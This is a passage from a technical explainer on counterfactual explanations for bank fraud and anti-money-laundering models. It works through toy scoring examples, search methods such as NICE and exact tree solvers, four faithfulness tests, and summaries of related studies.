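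|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £900 | £60 | 2.52 |
| New device | 1 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| New payee | 1 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| Spent in 24 hours | £1,300 | £120 | 1.18 |
| Payments in 24 hours | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The SHAP contributions sum to 7.70, which raises z from −4.70 to 3.0. The amount contributes the most, 2.52, but removing that alone leaves z at 0.48, and the payment passes only if z is below 0. Cutting the amount works only because it also lowers the spend, and SHAP lists that effect on a separate line. An analyst who sees the amount listed first might miss this and conclude that the payment was simply too large.

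The cut also has to exceed £750. At £200 per unit, that is a distance of 3.76, compared with 2.00 for switching both the device and the payee, which rank second and third. Changing the feature with the largest contribution is therefore not the smallest change that clears the payment. It would be if the bank measured distance by the number of features changed, but the analyst couldn't learn that from the SHAP table either.

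### Starting from a real payment

NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) searches the training data for the nearest record that the model correctly assigns to the other class. For a payment flagged as fraud, this would be a genuine payment that the model let through. NICE then copies that record's values into the flagged payment one at a time, each time choosing the feature with the highest reward, and stops when the decision changes. In the worst case it copies every value and ends with the genuine payment itself, so it always finds a counterfactual if the training data contain such a record.

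Brughmans and colleagues offer three rewards. The first is the fall in the score, which tends to give short explanations. The second is the fall in the score per unit of distance. The third multiplies the fall in the score by the improvement in plausibility, which they estimate with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild typical records and rebuilds unusual ones poorly.

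Suppose the nearest suitable record is a £500 payment from a known device to a new payee that was the only payment that day. It differs from the £900 payment in device, amount, 24-hour spend and payment count. With the first reward, NICE copies the device, which lowers z from 3.0 to 1.0, and then the amount, which lowers z to −0.2. The payment now passes, so the explanation is that it would have passed if it had been for £500 from a known device.

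The record this answer describes still has £1,300 of spending, though the customer's earlier £400 plus £500 makes £900. The answer also lowers the amount more than necessary, because NICE copies whole values from the neighbour, while any amount below £650 would have been enough with a known device. A variant that returns the neighbour itself avoids impossible records, but it may show one customer another customer's payment. The neighbour could also be an unreported fraud, since banks normally label a payment genuine when no one complains.

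Brughmans and colleagues compared their methods with six others on 40 public datasets, explaining 200 decisions for each model. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, are the closest of their models to boosted trees. These are some of the results for them:

| Method | Decisions explained | Average time each |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest real record, no copying | 100% | 0.06 seconds |
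| NICE, rewarding the fall in score | 100% | 0.57 seconds |
| Set search with average values | 72% | 1.5 seconds |
| DiCE without gradients | 63% | 34 minutes |

The 72% success rate understates how well the set search works for fraud. The search always succeeds in one direction, which is from flagged to passed if the average payment passes. DiCE would have been faster with access to gradients, which the researchers withheld from every method. None of the 40 datasets concerned fraud, and the team was testing its own algorithm, but the choice of data is unlikely to explain a gap between half a second and half an hour.

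### Exact search in tree ensembles

The methods so far return a valid counterfactual but cannot show that it is the nearest. For tree ensembles, a solver can. It describes every tree as a set of constraints and looks for the changed payment that satisfies them all at the smallest distance:

- in each tree, x′ ends in exactly one leaf, and meets every condition on the path to that leaf;
- the values of those leaves add up to less than the threshold;
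- x′ obeys the bank's own rules, such as fixed features and the link between amount and spend.

*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) builds the constraints tree by tree this way for both random forests and boosted trees.

A model with two trees shows why a search has to consider them together. One tree adds 0.9 for amounts of £500 or more and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. The other adds 0.8 for a new device and subtracts 0.7 for a known one. The bank flags a payment whose total is 0 or more, so it flags the £900 payment from a new device, which scores 1.7. Cutting the amount to £499 lowers the score to 0.4, and using a known device lowers it to 0.2, so the payment is still flagged after either change alone. Making both changes lowers the score to −1.1 and clears the payment. A search that took the counterfactuals of each tree alone would try £499, then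 the known device, and find no counterfactual for the whole model.

The survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes a shortcut researchers have used for tree ensembles. The method computes the counterfactuals of each tree and keeps any that also reverse the whole ensemble's decision. The survey warns that none may do so, because a change that works for one tree can alter the output of others.

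Trying every combination is infeasible for a real model. With ten split values on each of 87 features, the trees would divide the possible payments into 11⁸⁷ cells, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking each cell by ruling out large groups at once. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both whole-number and continuous variables, and report optimal answers within seconds on large datasets and ensembles. They can also add an isolation forest, a second set of trees that detects outliers, to keep the search among plausible payments. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares four kinds of exact solver on ten datasets, and extends one that previously handled only some random forests to boosted trees.

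An exact solver can also prove that no counterfactual exists under the bank's rules, which none of the other methods can do. That would help a reviewer whose sampling program has found none. However, the solver needs access to the whole model, and its answer is only as sensible as the distance measure it uses.

For a bank with boosted trees, exact search looks like the best choice for disputes and analyst reviews. Based on Mestre and colleagues' figures, the bank would need at most about 200 counterfactuals a day, which a single machine could finish in 33 minutes at ten seconds each. NICE or the set search would suit a bank that cannot give the solver its model, perhaps because a vendor supplies it. DiCE without gradients, at the 34 minutes per counterfactual given above, would need more than four days of computing for one day's cases.

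Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no explainer can guarantee all three of these properties: it always returns an answer, the answer contains only changed values, and those values reverse the decision whatever the other features are. They find that nearly all existing explainers do not guarantee the third. For example, "known device and known payee" clears the £900 payment, but the same device and payee would not clear a payment of £1,100.

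### Tests on fraud data

Researchers have run few of these algorithms on fraud data. In the most detailed account, the Delft master's thesis *Explainable AI*, Kumaar (2021) trained an XGBoost model on 2.77 million synthetic payments from the PaySim simulator, 8,213 of them fraudulent, and explained its decisions with DiCE. One counterfactual changed the model's classification of a payment from genuine to fraudulent by raising the amount from €13,717 to €14,025,256. For another payment, DiCE produced ten counterfactuals when any feature could change. It produced three when Kumaar restricted the amount to between €200,000 and €1,000,000 and also limited the sender's opening balance, and none when only one balance feature could change.

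Kumaar judged the results diverse but unfeasible, partly because one feature in the data equals the new balance plus the amount minus the old balance, so changing any of these alone gives an impossible record. The thesis also concludes that counterfactuals do not always exist under a user's constraints. That may be true, but finding three by sampling does not show that there are only three. An exact solver would have settled the question. Most of the examples go from genuine to fraudulent, but someone reviewing a flag needs the reverse. In the one example that went from fraud to genuine, the changes were again too large to be realistic.

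Raufi, Finnegan and Longo (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of SHAP, LIME, ANCHORS, and DICE*, compared the four methods on a card fraud neural network built on 25,128 instances. SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which finds rules that are enough to fix a decision, also did better than DiCE on stability, separability (whether different payments get different explanations) and similarity (whether similar payments get similar ones). These are reasonable tests of an attribution, which should give one answer per payment. They put DiCE at a disadvantage because it is designed to return several different answers and often starts from a random point. A bank can remove some of this variation by fixing the random seed. The tests also do not measure whether the changed payment would pass, which is the main thing a reviewer needs from a counterfactual.

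*An Application of LatentCF++ on Providing Counterfactual Explanations for Fraud Detection*, another thesis, tests a method that runs gradient descent on an autoencoder's compressed version of a payment, which should keep the result close to realistic payments. With a convolutional network as the fraud model, a nearest-neighbour lookup beat the method on validity, and ordinary gradient descent on the features beat it on proximity. The lookup's higher validity is some evidence for starting from real payments, as NICE does.

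Fraud is also rare, and Zagorac (2024), in *A Study on Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether rare classes make counterfactuals worse. The thesis found little consistent effect across its datasets and methods. It used credit and income data, so the results apply to fraud only by analogy, but its searches ran from the rare class to the common one, as a search from flagged to passed would. On a German credit dataset, the share of valid counterfactuals from Wachter's method fell from 99% to 27% when Zagorac made the data imbalanced, while a greedy search stayed at 100%. The counterfactuals from Wachter's method were close to records that the model classified as good, but far from records that really were good.

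Zagorac also varied the probability at which the search stops, between 0.5 and 0.95, and concluded that a stricter setting makes Wachter's method more sensitive to imbalance. The results support this on two datasets but not on the German one, where validity fell by 72 percentage points at 0.5 and by 9 at 0.95. In practice, a bank should rescore every counterfactual before showing it to anyone, especially if the method uses gradients.

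### The card dataset that no reviewer can read

Many fraud studies, including the Gothenburg thesis *Credit Card Fraud Detection by Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, use the same public dataset of European card payments. The dataset contains 284,807 payments, of which 492, or about one in 580, are fraudulent. To protect customers, the providers released only the time and amount in their original form. They converted the other features into 28 principal components, named V1 to V28, and did not publish the originals. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, with weights chosen so that the first few components capture most of the variation.

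An algorithm can find counterfactuals in this data and report their validity and distance. But the result might be that the payment would have passed if V14 had been −1.1 instead of −4.3, which no analyst can check against an account and no customer can act on.

Knowing the weights would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a bank had turned the toy model's two yes/no features into two components:

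C₁ = 0.8 × (new device) + 0.6 × (new payee)
C₂ = −0.6 × (new device) + 0.8 × (new payee)

The flagged payment has C₁ = 1.4 and C₂ = 0.2. A search for the fewest changes might lower C₁ to 0.4 and leave C₂ alone. Converting back gives a new device value of 0.2 and a new payee value of 0.4, which no payment can have. Switching to a known device is a realistic change to one feature, but it changes both components and so counts as two changes. The number of changed components therefore does not measure how many features of the payment changed. A paper that reports short, close counterfactuals on this dataset has tested the search algorithm, but it has not shown that anyone could use the explanations.

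### Models that read payment graphs and raw histories

The methods above assume a table with one row per payment. Newer fraud models often use the connections between accounts, or a customer's full payment history, so a counterfactual has to change those instead.

A graph model treats accounts as points and payments as links, and an account's score depends on its neighbours. A counterfactual might remove a link, add one or change an account's features. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022) show in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* that most methods minimise a weighted sum of two terms, one for the prediction and one for how much the graph changes, much like Wachter's loss. The real graphs in their survey are social networks, molecules and biological networks, so the tests give little evidence of how well the methods work on payments.

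Many graph methods only delete links. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and Velardi, 2026) uses the gradient to add links as well, and to change node features. It reports gains of up to 56.3% in validity over earlier methods across 18 benchmarks. Adding links is questionable for a bank, however. "This account would have passed if it had also received money from these three accounts" may be true of the model, but it is a strange explanation to give a customer and would help a money launderer avoid detection.

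Graph models for fraud still tend to come with attributions. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses SHAP for the features and GNNExplainer to pick out the most influential links. On 120 flagged accounts, the top links matched, with 87% fidelity, the other parties that investigators had marked. This suggests the links could help an investigator decide where to look first. But the fidelity score measures agreement with people and does not test whether removing the links would clear the account.

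The money-laundering detection system in *KONTOGRAPH* produces two types of counterfactual. One names specific payments whose absence would have prevented the alert, and the other names only an aggregate indicator, such as a total. The system drafts passages for reports to the authorities from both types, and originally used the same template for both. For the aggregate type, the template produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", which presented the alert as resting on payments when the system had identified none. The developers now generate separate wording for aggregate counterfactuals, stating that they do not identify any conduct to report. A bank that turns counterfactuals into text needs to make the same distinction, because "spending was too high" and "this £400 transfer was the problem" call for different checks.

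Models that read raw payment histories now compete strongly with boosted trees. *FraudTransformer* (2025), which adapts the GPT architecture to sequences of payments and their timing, beat XGBoost, LightGBM and logistic regression on a large HSBC dataset. *ID2Pattern* (2026) compares its model with many others of this kind, from recurrent networks to large models that are first trained on customers' histories and then trained to detect fraud.

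These models have no "spent in 24 hours" column to change, so a counterfactual edits the payment history. Suppose the toy customer's two earlier payments were £150 and £250. Deleting the £250 payment lowers the spend to £1,050 and the count to 2, so z falls from 3.0 to 2.25. Deleting both gives 1.6, and the current payment is still flagged. Deleting a payment changes the count and the spend together, which removes the problem of linked features. But it can break other rules, for example by leaving a refund without its purchase. Some models read a fixed number of past payments. The IBM design in *ID2Pattern*'s comparison reads six, so deleting one may add an older payment to the input, and the score then reflects two changes.

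Gradient descent does not solve this either, because many of these models convert each payment into numbers before processing it, and descent on those numbers can end at a point that matches no payment. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) addresses sequences whose events must respect rules about time, which is closer to what payment histories need. Its criteria are the same as those of the methods for tables: a reversed decision, few and small changes, plausibility and variety.

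When a language model reviews the alerts, a counterfactual can change the evidence it sees. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) removes or replaces a key item in a money-laundering alert's file and checks whether the model's decision and reasoning change accordingly. If the model still cites a removed item, its explanation did not depend on the evidence it cited. The system limits the number of edits and rejects impossible ones, such as negative amounts or conflicting timestamps.

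## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

The search for a counterfactual ends with a changed payment that the model should have passed. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model. Readers take a counterfactual to mean that the model would have passed this exact payment, that the bank would then have released it, that similar payments would pass too, and that the same will hold next month. The first claim can be true when the others are false, so each needs its own test. The bank can run all four tests on its own computers before anyone reads the explanation.

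### Test 1: score the changed payment again

The bank scores the changed payment with the model that made the decision, and the counterfactual fails if the score still reaches the threshold. The bank needs this check even though the search has already scored the payment, because the search may have scored the wrong thing.

The search may have used a surrogate, a simpler copy of the model that a bank may fit when it buys the model from a vendor. If a surrogate of the toy model gives a z that is 0.01 too low, it would pass a payment of £152 from the new device to the new payee, at z = −0.002, but the real model gives that payment a z of 0.008 and flags it. Errors this small matter because searches look for the nearest payment that passes, which usually lies right at the threshold. Of the four counterfactuals for the £900 payment compared earlier, three have a z of −0.004: £149 with nothing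 else changed, £649 from a known device, and £524 to a known payee. The fourth, which switches both device and payee, has a z of −0.5, so an error of 0.01 wouldn't change its result.

The search may also have used an old version of the right model, or the same version before it was converted for live use. That conversion shifted alerts in KONTOGRAPH.

A third mistake is to score a row of features that no payment could produce. Suppose a search returns the £900 payment from a known device, with only £200 spent in the past 24 hours. Then z = −6 + 2.7 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = −0.1, and the model passes it. But the 24-hour figure includes the payment itself, so it cannot be below £900. If the bank rebuilds the features from the changed payment and the customer's actual history, spending is £1,300 again, z is 1.0, and the bank flags the payment. Rescoring the same row would miss this, so the test should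 start from the payment.

Which version of the model an explanation should be checked against depends on the question. An auditor who asks why the bank stopped a payment in March needs an explanation of the model that was running then, so the bank has to keep its old versions and the feature values from that time, but a customer who wants to try the payment again needs an explanation of the current model.

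### Test 2: run it through the whole decision system

A fixed rule can still block a payment that the model passes. Suppose the toy bank blocks every payment of £500 or more to a new payee, whatever its score. The rule would stop the £649 payment from a known device, even though the model passes it. The other three counterfactuals still work because each involves a known payee or an amount below £500. The bank can prevent such failures by including its rules in the search for counterfactuals, as the definition from Fernández-Loría and colleagues already allows.

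To run this test, the bank has to replace the original payment with the changed one. If it submits the changed payment as an additional one, the velocity features count both. The £900 payment from a known device to a known payee would then be the fourth in 24 hours and bring the spending to £2,200, so z = −6 + 2.7 + 2.2 + 2.0 = 0.9. The bank would flag it and wrongly conclude that the counterfactual was false. The same calculation applies to a real customer who tries again within a day, if the bank's windows count blocked attempts.

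A bank can't check an explanation of a manual override by rerunning the changed payment, because an analyst might decide differently the second time. If the changed payment's score falls in the review band, the bank can say only that the payment would have gone to an analyst. Research on faithfulness tends to leave out human decisions. For example, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) considers only credit refusals that the model and its threshold make alone.

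### Test 3: test the neighbourhood

Thieves often test stolen details with a very small payment before making a large one. A tree ensemble could easily learn this pattern, so suppose the toy model now adds 3.0 to z for any payment under £5 from a new device. Everything else stays the same, including the £400 of earlier payments.

| Amount, from a new device to a new payee | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
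| £900 | 3.0 | flagged |
| £150 | 0 | flagged |
| £149 | −0.004 | passes |
| £5 | −0.58 | passes |
| £4 | 2.4 | flagged |

The £149 counterfactual is still valid and passes the first two tests. But almost anyone who reads it will conclude that any smaller amount would also have passed, which is false at £4. An analyst who relied on it might treat a £4 payment from the same phone as harmless, when the model has learned to treat it as a sign of fraud.

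The simplest way to find such exceptions is to score many payments near the counterfactual. Payments under £5 make up about 3% of the range from £0 to £150, so 50 amounts drawn at random from that range would all be £5 or more about 18% of the time. With 200 amounts, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Random sampling becomes less reliable as more features vary, because an exception can occupy a much smaller share of the possible payments. For a tree ensemble, the bank can instead use an exact solver to search for a flagged payment within the stated limits. If the solver proves that there is none, the limits are safe.

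*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* sorts the conclusions people draw into three kinds. The first, monotonicity, is the loan applicant's assumption from earlier that going further than the counterfactual cannot hurt. If she needs two years to save the money, her plan also assumes stability of the counterfactual, because her age and income will have changed by then as well as her balance. She may also assume stability around the input, which means the same advice would work for applicants much like her. All three assumptions can fail. For monotonicity, the paper shows a random forest, trained on tabular data, that reverses its decision again when someone works more hours than the counterfactual requires.

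These properties have exact definitions. Let f be the fraud score, t the threshold, x₀ the flagged payment and x_C the counterfactual, so that f(x₀) ≥ t and f(x_C) < t. Written for fraud, where a low score is the good outcome, they are:

- **Monotonicity.** Take a set of payments that includes x_C and in which every payment passes. It is monotone in a feature if every payment in it still passes after that feature moves any distance further in the helpful direction.
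- **Stability of the counterfactual.** There are limits l and u for each feature, with l < x_C < u, such that f(x) < t for every payment x between them.
- **Stability around the input.** There are limits l and u, with l < x₀ < u, such that for every payment x between them, f(x) ≥ t and f(x + (x_C − x₀)) < t. In words, the bank flags all these payments, and the same change would clear every one of them.

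The £149 payment is not monotone in the amount, because of the rule for payments under £5. It is only just stable. If the customer's earlier payments had come to £404 instead of £400, z would be 0 and the bank would flag it. A counterfactual of £100 is further from the original but gives the reader more to rely on, because any amount from £5 to just under £125 passes as long as there are no more than two earlier payments and they total less than £500. The bank can check this by calculating z only for the worst case, £125 with £500 of earlier spending, where z is exactly 0. This works because, above £5, every increase in a feature raises the toy model's score. In a tree ensemble the score can rise anywhere within the limits, so the solver has to check the whole range.

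The switch to a known device and a known payee also holds for similar payments: with the same earlier payments, it applies to every amount from £150 to just under £1,025, so an analyst could use it for several similar flags. "Cut the payment by £751" works only for amounts from £756 to just under £901.

The sample loan card also has a statement of the third kind, that applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice. The card explains a single decision tree, so such limits are easy to find. An ensemble of 250 trees splits the possible payments far more finely, and the limits may be too narrow to help anyone, though the card would at least show that.

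If the model were built so that a smaller amount could never raise the score, the simple reading of the £149 counterfactual would be safe, but the model could no longer use tiny payments as a warning sign. A fraud team is unlikely to give up a real signal for tidier explanations, and stating the £5 limit is a much smaller burden.

### Test 4: repeat after retraining

Thieves change their methods, so banks retrain their fraud models, and a counterfactual for the old version may fail on the new one. Suppose the bank retrains the toy model and only the constant changes, from −6 to −5.9. No payment's fraud probability moves by more than 2.5 percentage points. The limits on the amount still shift:

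| Device and payee | Passes below, old model | Passes below, new model | Counterfactual | Still passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device, new payee | £150 | £125 | £149 | no |
| Known device, new payee | £650 | £625 | £649 | no |
| New device, known payee | £525 | £500 | £524 | no |
| Known device, known payee | £1,025 | £1,000 | £900 | yes |

Three of the four counterfactuals fail after a change to the model's weights that hardly anyone would notice in the bank's overall results. Moving the threshold can also make counterfactuals fail, and a fraud team may move it just because it has fewer analysts that month.

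Adding a margin to the search helps counterfactuals keep passing after the model is retrained. If the search aims for a fraud probability below 0.45 instead of 0.5, the £149 counterfactual becomes £99, which passes under both versions but is £50 further from the original amount. To choose the size of the margin, the bank can store its counterfactuals, rescore them whenever it retrains and record how many still pass. Before the next release, it can also train several versions on slightly different samples of the same data and keep only the counterfactuals that pass in all of them.

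If this check fails, the original explanation was still true of the model that made the decision, and that may be all an auditor needs. The failure is a problem for anyone who acts on the explanation later.

### How little one counterfactual proves about a complex model

The £5 exception raises a more general question, which is how much a reader can infer from a counterfactual without any limits attached. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a mathematical answer. They start with F, the set of all models that the reader thinks the bank might be using. The bank's score for the payment x₀ rules out some of them, leaving F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, leaving F_explain. They then draw a random sample S of other payments and compare the patterns of scores that the two sets of models can produce on it. The explanation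 is informative if

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

which means that there is some chance that the explanation excludes a pattern the score alone had left open. If it never does, the reader has learned nothing about how the model treats other payments.

How much a reader can learn about the model from an ordinary counterfactual, one that reverses the decision but need not be the nearest, depends on how complex the model could be. Suppose a reader learns that the £900 payment would have passed if it had been sent from a known device to a known payee, and knows only that the model is a decision tree of some depth. For any thousand other payments and any pattern of scores on them, a deep enough tree can produce those scores and still pass the changed payment by giving it a tiny leaf of its own, so the counterfactual rules out no pattern of scores. Günther and colleagues prove the same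 for continuous and for differentiable functions. Their theorem assumes features that vary continuously, which yes/no features do not, but amounts and spending totals come close.

The result changes if the reader knows that the tree has limited depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so once the sample is larger than that, the tree has no spare leaf for the counterfactual. A bank's ensemble does have limited depth, so the theorem helps, but only a little. Combining 250 trees of depth six into one tree, for example, could give a depth of up to 1,500, and so up to 2^1,500 leaves. The theorem also guarantees only some chance of excluding some pattern.

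Counterfactuals that are provably the nearest are more informative, because they also show that the model would flag every closer payment. With the MAD of £200 used earlier, changing the device and payee gives a counterfactual two units away. If the bank can prove that no closer payment passes, the reader also knows that the model would have flagged the original payment at any amount between £500 and £1,300. A heuristic search such as DiCE cannot support that inference, which is another reason to prefer an exact solver when the bank has access to the model.

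Switching to another kind of explanation does not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even when the model adds up one deep tree per feature, the structure that suits SHAP best. Anchor rules are also uninformative unless they hold without exception. Showing a reader several explanations does not help, since the negative results extend to any finite number.

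They conclude that explanations of this kind can be useful for every payment only if the model is already simple. That seems too pessimistic for a bank, which can add the information the reader is missing. *We Need Explanation Cards* proves that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, and that one with either kind is informative whatever the rest of the model looks like. The limits stated on the card are what make the counterfactual informative. The result matters less for a developer who uses counterfactuals to look for bugs and can test each idea on the model than for a customer or outside auditor who receives a single sentence and cannot test it.

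### Plausible or faithful

Some valid counterfactuals exist only because of an accident in the model. Suppose the splits in the toy bank's trees overlap so that z drops by 4 for payments between £940 and £950 from a new device to a new payee, although the training data contained no such payments. At £940, z = −0.6 + 3.76 − 4 = −0.84, and the payment passes. The nearest counterfactual for the £900 payment is now the same payment with £40 added, at a distance of only 0.2, which is true of the model but absurd as an explanation.

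Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual like this unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a path connects it to a real training example that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the model's decision stays the same along the whole path. In practice, Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of small steps between sampled points. The £940 payment has no such chain, because the model flags it again if the amount moves past either edge of the gap, or if only the device or only the payee changes.

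To measure how common unjustified counterfactuals are, they sampled points around each case in a test set, out to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They counted a point with the other decision as unjustified if it didn't connect to real data. Across five combinations of dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the Boston housing data, 63% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby with a random forest of 200 trees, compared with 29% with a support vector machine, which has smoother boundaries. Logistic regression, which has the same form as the original toy model, has no unjustified counterfactuals.

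Even in cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, the three search methods tested returned justified ones 63% to 100% of the time. The rates were lowest on the small iris flower dataset and were 94% to 98% on the reoffending data. None of the data concerned fraud, so the rates don't estimate what a bank would find, but they are a reason for it to run the check on its own model.

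A bank could avoid the £940 answer by searching only among plausible payments, for example with the autoencoder in NICE or the isolation forest in an exact solver. The analyst would then see the counterfactual with the known device and known payee, which is valid and far more useful. But filtering this way would also hide the gap in the model, and a thief who found it could send £940 at a time. The team that maintains the model should therefore see the unfiltered counterfactuals, while analysts and customers see the plausible ones.

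In Patrick Altmeyer's work, a faithful counterfactual must do more than be valid. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as plausible if it resembles real examples of the target class, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. ECCCo, an earlier method of Altmeyer's, searches for faithful counterfactuals by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty is the energy of the changed record, which is the model's output for the target class with the sign reversed. Low energy means that the record is typical of the class as the model has learned it, so the search continues past the threshold to records that the model classifies with confidence.

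The alternative is to train a separate model of what realistic data look like and search within that. REVISE does this with a kind of autoencoder, so its results depend partly on how good the autoencoder is. ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals only if the classifier itself has learned what realistic data look like. An implausible counterfactual is then evidence about the classifier, which a reviewer could miss if a separate model had made the counterfactual look realistic.

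Counterfactual training changes the model instead of the explanation. Each round of training generates counterfactuals for some of the examples, compares them with real examples of the target class, and adjusts the model to make the two more alike. It also reuses unfinished counterfactuals, which have moved only slightly from the original, to teach the model not to change its decision over tiny differences. The comparison leaves out features that nobody can change, such as age, and this pushes the model to rely on them less.

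Altmeyer and colleagues compared models trained this way with ordinary neural networks on nine datasets. The average distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class fell by about 10% on each of two credit datasets. A second measure, which compares the two groups as a whole, fell by 50% on one and 25% on the other. With age held fixed, the change needed to reach a counterfactual was 66% smaller on one credit dataset but 18% larger on the other.

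The method needs gradients, so a bank that uses boosted trees cannot apply it as it stands. Even a bank with a neural network would have to confirm that the new model caught as much fraud as the old one. Explanations from the new model would not apply to payments that the old one had already stopped.

### Evidence from financial crime

Two studies from 2026 measure explanations of money-laundering alerts, and they measure very different things.

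In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a language model decides whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert and writes the reasons. The removal score measures how reliably the model's citations and reasoning adjust when a key piece of evidence is removed from the alert's file. The flip rate is the share of alerts for which the system can name a small, realistic change that would alter the outcome.

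| System | Flip rate | Removal score | F1 for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure. Retrieval gives the model a fixed set of documents to cite, such as bank policy, customer details and transactions. Adding the counterfactual checks made the explanations considerably more faithful and the decisions slightly better. About a quarter of the removals still went wrong in the full system, which found no valid change for 42% of alerts.

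The flip rate is weaker evidence than the removal score because it is measured on a stand-in, either a set of rules approximating bank policy or a small scoring model. It shows how often the system can find a change that alters the stand-in's outcome, so it has the surrogate problem from test 1. The full system also uses the stand-in to filter its counterfactuals, so some improvement on this measure is expected. A low flip rate does not necessarily mean the explanations are bad, because some alerts rest on so many facts that no small change would reverse them.

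The removal test reruns the language model, so it comes closer to testing the explanation. It can still mislead a reviewer who checks only the decision. In the toy model, making the device a known one lowers z from 3.0 to 1.0 but leaves the payment flagged, so the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the device did not matter.

The study also defines a stability test, which checks that the decision stays the same after irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions. The main results table has no figure for this test. The data are synthetic, though one of the main sources, a set of 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, was generated from a statistical model of a real bank's records.

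In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with a full list of the laundering rings in the data, which banks rarely have. They trained graph models on 5.08 million synthetic transactions, 0.1% of them illicit, and used GNNExplainer to pick the links that mattered most for each of 35 laundering transactions. They measured the overlap between those links and the true ring as the number of links in both sets divided by the number in either. GNNExplainer's overlap averaged 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for the model's own attention weights and 1.0% for links chosen at random.

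That is about twenty times better than chance, but it still leaves an investigator with a poor map. On average, only about 31% of the links that GNNExplainer chose belonged to the ring. Results also varied by type of ring:

| Pattern | Overlap, GNNExplainer | Overlap, attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in (many accounts pay one) | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Cycle (money returns to its start) | 18.3% | 1.9% |
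| Gather-scatter (money collects in one account, then spreads) | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Stack (money passes through several layers) | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Each row is a rough estimate because it covers only five transactions. Stacks scored poorly because, on average, only 24% of the ring was close enough to the transaction for the model to use. The researchers scored each explanation only against the part of the ring the model could use, and they left out another pattern where it could use none of the ring, so a full comparison would give worse results.

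More importantly, the overlap measures whether the explanation matches the crime, not whether it is faithful to the model, although Shahbazi and colleagues call it faithfulness. If a model caught a laundering transaction because of its payment format and ignored the ring, a faithful explanation would identify the format and score zero. A program that drew likely rings without using the model could score well. Overlap was higher for the models that detected more laundering, from about 12% for the weakest of the three to 21.4% for the strongest. Shahbazi and colleagues take this to mean that the better model's explanations are more faithful. But it is just as likely that the better model relied more on the rings and that GNNExplainer was equally faithful to all three. Deleting the links GNNExplainer chose and having the model score the transaction again would have helped to distinguish these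 possibilities.

### What a single score can settle

Which explanation ranks higher can depend on the measure, even among measures that query the model. Shanklin and colleagues study explanations that weight features or name the important ones, and prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how much of the score remains when only the named features are kept. Comprehensiveness is how much of it disappears when those features are removed. Infidelity measures how well the weights predict the change in the score when the inputs change.

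Suppose a model adds 4 points if the device is new, the login comes from abroad, or both. It adds another 3 points only if the payee is new and the amount is large. A payment with all four features scores 7. One explanation names the new device and another names the new payee.

| Explanation names | Score if only that feature stays | Fall in score if that feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 4 | 0 |
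| New payee | 0 | 3 |

The new device ranks higher on sufficiency because it keeps 4 of the 7 points on its own. The new payee ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing the new device loses no points, as the foreign login would still earn the same 4. Both rankings are correct. Sufficiency measures whether a feature was enough and comprehensiveness measures whether it was needed, and "important" can mean either.

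Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which changed inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the measures share an idea of faithfulness but differ in the claim they test. A score can therefore show whether a particular claim is accurate over a particular set of comparisons, but not whether the reader needed that claim. By their definition, the overlap with laundering rings would not count as a measure of faithfulness, because it does not measure how the model's score responds.

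American lenders must send people they refuse a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of SHAP. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the applications. Correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The equal split is a defensible way to assign responsibility, but it is poorly suited to finding errors, which is also what an analyst needs to do when checking a flagged payment for mistakes in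 the record.

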